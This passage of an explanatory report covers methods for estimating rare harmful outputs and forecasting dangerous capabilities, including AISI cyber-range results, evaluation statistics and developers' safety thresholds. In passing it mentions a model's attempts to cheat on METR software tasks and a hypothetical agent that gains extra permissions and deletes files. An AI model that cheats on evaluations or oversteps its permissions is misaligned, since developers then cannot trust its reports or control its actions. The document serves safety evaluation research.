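| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | about 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large, about a factor of 50. Some very bad forecasts must account for much of it, because 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous errors, and the extreme-value method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

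In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each request and counted those that contained a keyword. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This version requires some observed successes, so the researchers sampled 500 responses per request when fewer than ten requests had produced any.

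The deployments in these tests were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluations, because checking forecasts for billions of requests would be too expensive. The method also assumes that future requests resemble those in the evaluation. Attackers adapt their requests to the model, so the evaluation may not include the riskiest kinds.

### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified problem in which they could check very low estimates. The task was to estimate how often a model would output one particular token when given a random string of tokens. The models always output the most likely next token, so only the input was random. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates by running 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. The target tokens had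 rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, so ordinary sampling with that budget would usually have found nothing.

They tried two approaches. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. Each input that produces the rare output counts as p/q, where p is the input's probability under the original distribution and q its probability under the altered one. Suppose the inputs that trigger a one-in-a-million output become 10,000 times as common. The output then appears in 1% of samples, or about 100 times in 10,000. Each appearance counts as 1/10,000, so the average over all 10,000 samples is about one in a million, the original probability.

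If the altered distribution almost never includes some of the important ways of triggering the output, most estimates will be too low. Wu and Hilton built one version that adjusts the probabilities at each position in the input separately, using gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely. Another version moves through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, which lets it find combinations of tokens that together make the output more likely.

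Højmark and colleagues view expert best-of-N as importance sampling with the wrong correction. The expert's choices change the distribution of actions, but the correction used, 1/(i · (i + 1)), is not the ratio p/q.

### Estimating a rate without finding an example

Importance sampling makes successes more common, but it still has to find some. The other approach that Wu and Hilton tried, activation extrapolation, does not. Its main version works as follows:

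1. Run the model on about 65,000 random inputs and record its internal state just before the output.
2. Split each state into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Combine each part of the first kind with each part of the other kind, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial states.
4. Calculate the share of these states that would produce the target.

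Suppose an output occurs only when both parts are unusual in a particular way, and each part is unusual in that way once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the output occurs once in 100 million inputs, so a sample of 65,000 inputs will almost certainly contain no example. But the sample will contain about six or seven examples of each unusual part, and combining them gives about 43 successes among the 4.3 billion artificial states, which matches the true rate of one in 100 million.

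The method goes wrong if the two parts are not independent. It also gains little if one part alone determines the output.

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They scored each estimate by

true rate / estimate - log(true rate / estimate) - 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the average scores, where lower is better:

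| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On the four-layer model, the best method was typically off by a factor of about five, compared with 14 for the constant guess. (These factors come from a version of the comparison that penalized high and low estimates equally.)

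Importance sampling did better, but Wu and Hilton give an example in which it would fail even though the rate is easy to estimate. In their example, a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, so a method that searches for one would estimate a rate of zero. But the rate can be estimated without finding such an input, by treating the output as random.

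### What changed in 2026

Many of the raw estimates in this comparison were zero, which makes the score infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. An evaluator with a real model wouldn't know those rates.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so it doesn't need this adjustment. The score also lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an equally large overestimate. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, so its lead in the earlier comparison may have depended partly on the adjustment.

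They also proposed a new method that applies the idea behind milestones to internal states, using what statisticians call multilevel splitting. It draws artificial states from a distribution fitted to the model's real ones and scores each by how close it is to producing the target token. It then raises the required score in rounds, discarding the states that fall short, copying the others and varying the copies. The estimated success rate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If a tenth of the states survive each of eight rounds, the estimate is 1 in 100 million.

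The best method on Wu and Hilton's test problems depended on how heavily low estimates were penalized relative to high ones. When the two counted about equally, multilevel splitting beat the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When low estimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation did better because its errors were mostly on the high side. A developer who fears missing a hazard might reasonably prefer activation extrapolation, even though it was less accurate overall.

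The rarest results are also uncertain because, at a rate of 1 in a billion, even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples, which gives the "true" rate a random error of 48%. Multilevel splitting can also find internal states that no actual text would produce. Both studies used tiny models, random strings of tokens and single-token outputs, a far simpler setting than an agent completing a task.

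### Rare outputs longer than one token

More recent work applies importance sampling to whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. It samples from a copy of the model steered towards unsafe behaviour, then corrects for the steering. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduces the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 when the harmful behaviour occurs in about 1 in 10,000 responses. But building the steered copy requires examples of the behaviour, which are hard to get when it is very rare.

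Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement by training a copy of the model towards a substitute goal that is easier to measure. For example, if the danger is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important files, they suggest training the copy to issue the delete command more often. The copy then also produces the full event more often, and weighting its outputs gives the original model's rate.

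They tested the method on more than 300 rare events in two language models, the larger with about 2.6 billion weights. For the events that were easiest to verify, with rates below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training the copy is counted.

The main danger is again that the estimate will be too low. Training can teach the copy one easy way to produce the event while making other ways less likely. If the original model would mostly use those other ways, the samples will miss them, and the evaluator can't tell from the samples that anything is missing. For a difficult agent task, the evaluator must also find a substitute goal that favours all the important routes to success, which is similar to the problem that made milestones fail.

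### Using the estimates in a forecast

All of these methods estimate rates for a model that already exists. To forecast a take-off, an evaluator would have to apply one of them to several saved copies from a training run, or to models of several sizes, and extrapolate the results. None of these studies did this.

Errors that are tolerable for one model could spoil such a forecast. Suppose a success rate rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million between two saved copies, and each estimate can be off by a factor of five in either direction. The measured change could then be anything from a fall of 60% to a 250-fold rise. The errors would cancel if both estimates were off by the same factor in the same direction. But if the method misses a route to success, its error may not stay constant, because the agent may use that route more often as training continues.

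## What early measurements say about dangerous capabilities

Many tests for hazardous skills, such as hacking, end without a single success, but the number of failures still puts an upper limit on the success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3, the limit is close to 3/n, which is about 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

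This limit applies to one attempt, but a deployed model gets many. If the true success rate equals the limit, another n attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so n failed tests can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one success in the next n attempts. To show with the same confidence that a deployment has less than a 1% chance of producing any success, an evaluator needs about 300 failed tests for every attempt the deployment allows. If users could try 10,000 times, the evaluator would need three million tests.

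### Whether a failure erases progress

On a task with several steps, an evaluator can do better by testing each step from a prepared starting state, as the milestone method does. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out what an evaluator can conclude when an agent fails every such test. The conclusion depends on what happens after a mistake in deployment. If the agent's session ends, it has to start the task again, but if it keeps its files, it can retry the step that went wrong.

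Suppose a task has four steps and an agent gets ten attempts, each at a single step with a 1% chance of success. If every failure restarts the task, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a run can start at any of the first seven attempts and has a probability of 0.01^4, or 1 in 100 million, so the chance of finishing is at most 7 in 100 million. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the four successes can fall on any of the ten attempts. There are 210 ways to choose those four attempts, so the bound rises to 210 in 100 million.

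With B attempts and k steps, the 7 becomes B - k + 1, and the 210 becomes the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B, which grows much faster. These are the approximate chances of finishing the same task when the agent has more attempts:

| Attempts | Every failure restarts the task | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 in 100 million | 2 in a million |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1.8% |
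| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their analysis to results from the Google DeepMind study that introduced the milestone method. In that study, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed ten unaided runs at every milestone of a four-milestone task, for forty failures per model. If every failure restarts the task, these results imply with 97.5% confidence that such an agent could make 169 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. A computer-assisted proof raises that number to 185. If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, the number is 10.

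The figure of 169 comes from the worst case that the record allows. Forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at all four milestones. (A single milestone could have a rate of 31%, but only if the other three had rates of zero, and then the agent could never finish.) At 8.8% each, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600. Such a run can begin at 166 places within 169 attempts, so the total chance is just under 1%. Forty failures on the complete task would not have certified even one attempt, because the success rate could still be 8.8%, which is above 1%.

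For large deployments, the number of tests needed depends almost entirely on whether a failure restarts the task or the agent keeps its progress. Certifying a risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-step task takes about 1,200 failed tests in the first case and about 16 million in the second.

All of these figures rest on the assumption, which the tests do not check, that an agent in a real deployment never has a higher chance of passing the next step than it had from the prepared state. This assumption fails if the agent learns from its failed attempts or finds another route. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, milestone estimates came out too low because agents found other routes.

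Success on different steps can also depend on the same hidden cause. Suppose an agent can do a two-step task only in the 1% of deployments where it has a particular tool, and always succeeds there. If each step is tested in a fresh deployment, the agent will pass each one 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 1 in 10,000 for the whole task, but the agent completes it in 1 in 100 deployments.

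### Partial progress in simulated cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. It counts how many steps of an attack each model completes, so it can record progress before any model finishes the attack.

The Last Ones is a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers tests from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was next with an average of 16 steps and no completions. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, seems to have reached roughly step 11, based on the result of an open model that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier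 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes as getting equally far.

The average number of steps doubled across three models released within about five months. Completions were zero for the first two models and three out of ten for the third, but the step count showed that a completion was getting closer.

The average number of steps completed was a poor predictor of which model would finish. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at its first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would complete about 22% of its runs. At that rate, ten runs with no completions would happen about 9% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten, so some of the later steps were probably harder than the earlier ones. Most of the rise in Mythos Preview's average came from its three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps,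 barely more than Opus 4.6's average of 16.

When a model stalls during a run, it may lack the hacking skill for one particular step, or it may be unable to plan and persist over a long task. As AISI points out, either is possible, and the stall alone isn't enough to tell which. A general improvement in persistence would fix the second problem without any training in hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that cyber skills increasingly arise as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A developer who tracks only hacking skills could therefore miss the general improvements that make a model better at cyber attacks.

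AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, centres on the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it at first, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections. An early obstacle can hide any amount of skill at later steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, and with so few attempts the rise could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more important, because the range went from unsolved to solved without a new model release.

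### Forecasts that were too slow

AISI also bases forecasts on shorter tasks that each test a few specific skills. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If a skill requires tasks eight times as long as models can currently manage, models need three doublings to reach it, which would take 24 months at the November rate and about 14 at the February rate.

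The next two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even the revised trend. The trend had looked stable, since leaving out any single earlier model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Forecasters face the same difficulty with the accelerated emergence that Hu and colleagues found in small models.

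By then the tests were also becoming too easy for the strongest models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep scores low enough to compare. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. A test suite that can distinguish between weak models may be useless for measuring strong ones, and evaluators then have to build a new suite and start a new trend.

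### Solved on first use

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range than The Last Ones, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
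|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also quotes AISI's chief executive as having expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

Small samples can't show how steep a jump from no successes to all successes was. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed twelve times in a row, its true success rate could have been as high as 22%, and a model that succeeds twelve times out of twelve could have a true rate as low as 78%. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The 3/n rule limits a model's success rate only under the conditions of the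 test. Larger samples would be affordable. At $168 per run, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, and 300 failures would bring the upper limit down to 1%. Failed runs may cost more than successful ones, though, because they tend to use up their whole budget.

AISI had no earlier trend on Zero Energy that could have given warning, because the first models it tested there included the ones that solved it. Other tests had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was strong at separate skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on individual network-attack challenges and 85% on finding and using software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The two models scored about the same on avoiding detection, at 51% and 52%.

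These seemingly small gains can make a large difference over a long task. If a model had to pass 20 steps in a row, it would finish 4% of the time at 85% per step, 29% at 94% and 82% at 99%. The challenges in Irregular's tests are not the steps of the Zero Energy range, so this arithmetic can't predict how a model would do there. But it suggests that once a model passes most tests of individual skills, its failures on the complete task are only weak evidence that it is far from succeeding.

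The partial results from April onwards therefore justified preparing for a model that could break into a better-defended network, but did not indicate that this ability would appear between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9 reports that AISI had to revise its forecasts upwards repeatedly during 2026.

The result is also limited evidence of what the models could do outside the laboratory, because OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. However, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Output tests of this kind also assume that the model is trying to do the task as intended. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

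### Thresholds with a safety margin

Developers have written frameworks that specify which capabilities call for stronger protection. A model could pass a dangerous level between two tests, so developers try to trigger a response early.

The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks expressed the interval between tests in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests after every fourfold increase, with warning thresholds set about sixfold below the dangerous level. Under its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its "early warning evaluations" were meant to leave a margin before a model reached a critical capability level. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

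A sixfold compute margin works only if the tests can detect low success rates. Suppose the danger begins at a success rate of 5%, success follows the task scaling law with an exponent of 0.5, and developers split extra compute evenly between model size and training data. A model with a sixth of the compute would then succeed 0.9% of the time. In ten attempts, an evaluator would have only a 9% chance of seeing any success. It would take about 330 attempts, all failures, to bring the 3/n limit below 0.9%. Without a sufficiently sensitive test, a model could enter the margin a framework requires without triggering any response.

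The margin is also wider than the two- to fourfold lead in compute that Snell and colleagues achieved with their forecasts. Nobody has identified an internal precursor for an ability as broad as hacking.

OpenAI's framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capability. One way for a model to reach Critical is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical.

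Another kind of safety margin is to act whenever a capability can't be ruled out, using the upper limit on what a model might do instead of the best estimate. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the best estimate of its success rate is zero, but the upper limit is 26%. Under this rule, a developer who runs few tests must take precautions sooner, and can delay them only by testing more.

Evaluators can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI tested the same model on Zero Energy and said its results supported the Critical rating. Both findings could be right, since the two organisations used different targets, but the clarity of a threshold that mentions "hardened targets" depends on the tests used to represent them.

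### Safety that depends on limited capability

Such measurements matter more when a developer has little else to rely on. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

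A safety argument based on limited capability holds only until a model gains the capability. Good behaviour might carry over to a more capable successor trained in the same way, though someone would have to check. But if a model is safe because it is weak, its successor might not be safe, so the developer needs to know how far the present model is from the dangerous level and how soon the next one could reach it. An evaluation that returns zero until the take-off can't be used to estimate either. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

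### When progress speeds up

How long a margin in compute lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. A sixfold margin lasts about nine months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and less than five months if it grows a hundredfold. OpenAI has proposed a scale that doesn't depend on time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare models by their loss after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Under this proposal, a developer would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

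*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes the post's rough forecast on this scale. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68.

How soon that is depends on how fast the loss falls. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Starting from 0.76, the two rates give very different dates:

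| Loss to reach | At the earlier rate | At the rate since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.7 years | 4.6 months |
| 0.68 | 3.6 years | 6 months |

Du and colleagues found that some test scores rise above chance at about the same loss in models of different sizes, which is one reason to forecast the loss at which a capability will appear. Developers can also use such a forecast to decide when to test, since they can measure loss during training. However, a forecaster who said in 2025 that a capability would appear at a loss of 0.70 could be exactly right about the loss and more than two years wrong about the date.

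The scale's numbers do not carry over to other companies' models, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. "Transformative capabilities" is also too vague to score as a forecast, because it does not specify a test that a model must pass or a result that would count as a false alarm. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. It therefore would not reflect a hazardous skill that developed during reinforcement learning.

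Two broad indexes of model capability, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend to match the acceleration. In a December 2026 note, METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the discrepancy. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis. If loss and capability can diverge in this way, a capability could appear at a higher or lower loss than expected from past models.

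The faster rate also may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep fall is a one-time catch-up, and extrapolating from it would predict the next capabilities too early. The recent rate covers less than ten months, which is too short a period to show whether it will last.

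Evaluators still have to plan for the faster rate, because building tests takes time. Over the five months that AISI spent on Zero Energy, a loss would have fallen by 0.009 at the earlier rate and by 0.065 at the rate since February. The second figure is slightly more than the entire drop from 0.76 to 0.70.
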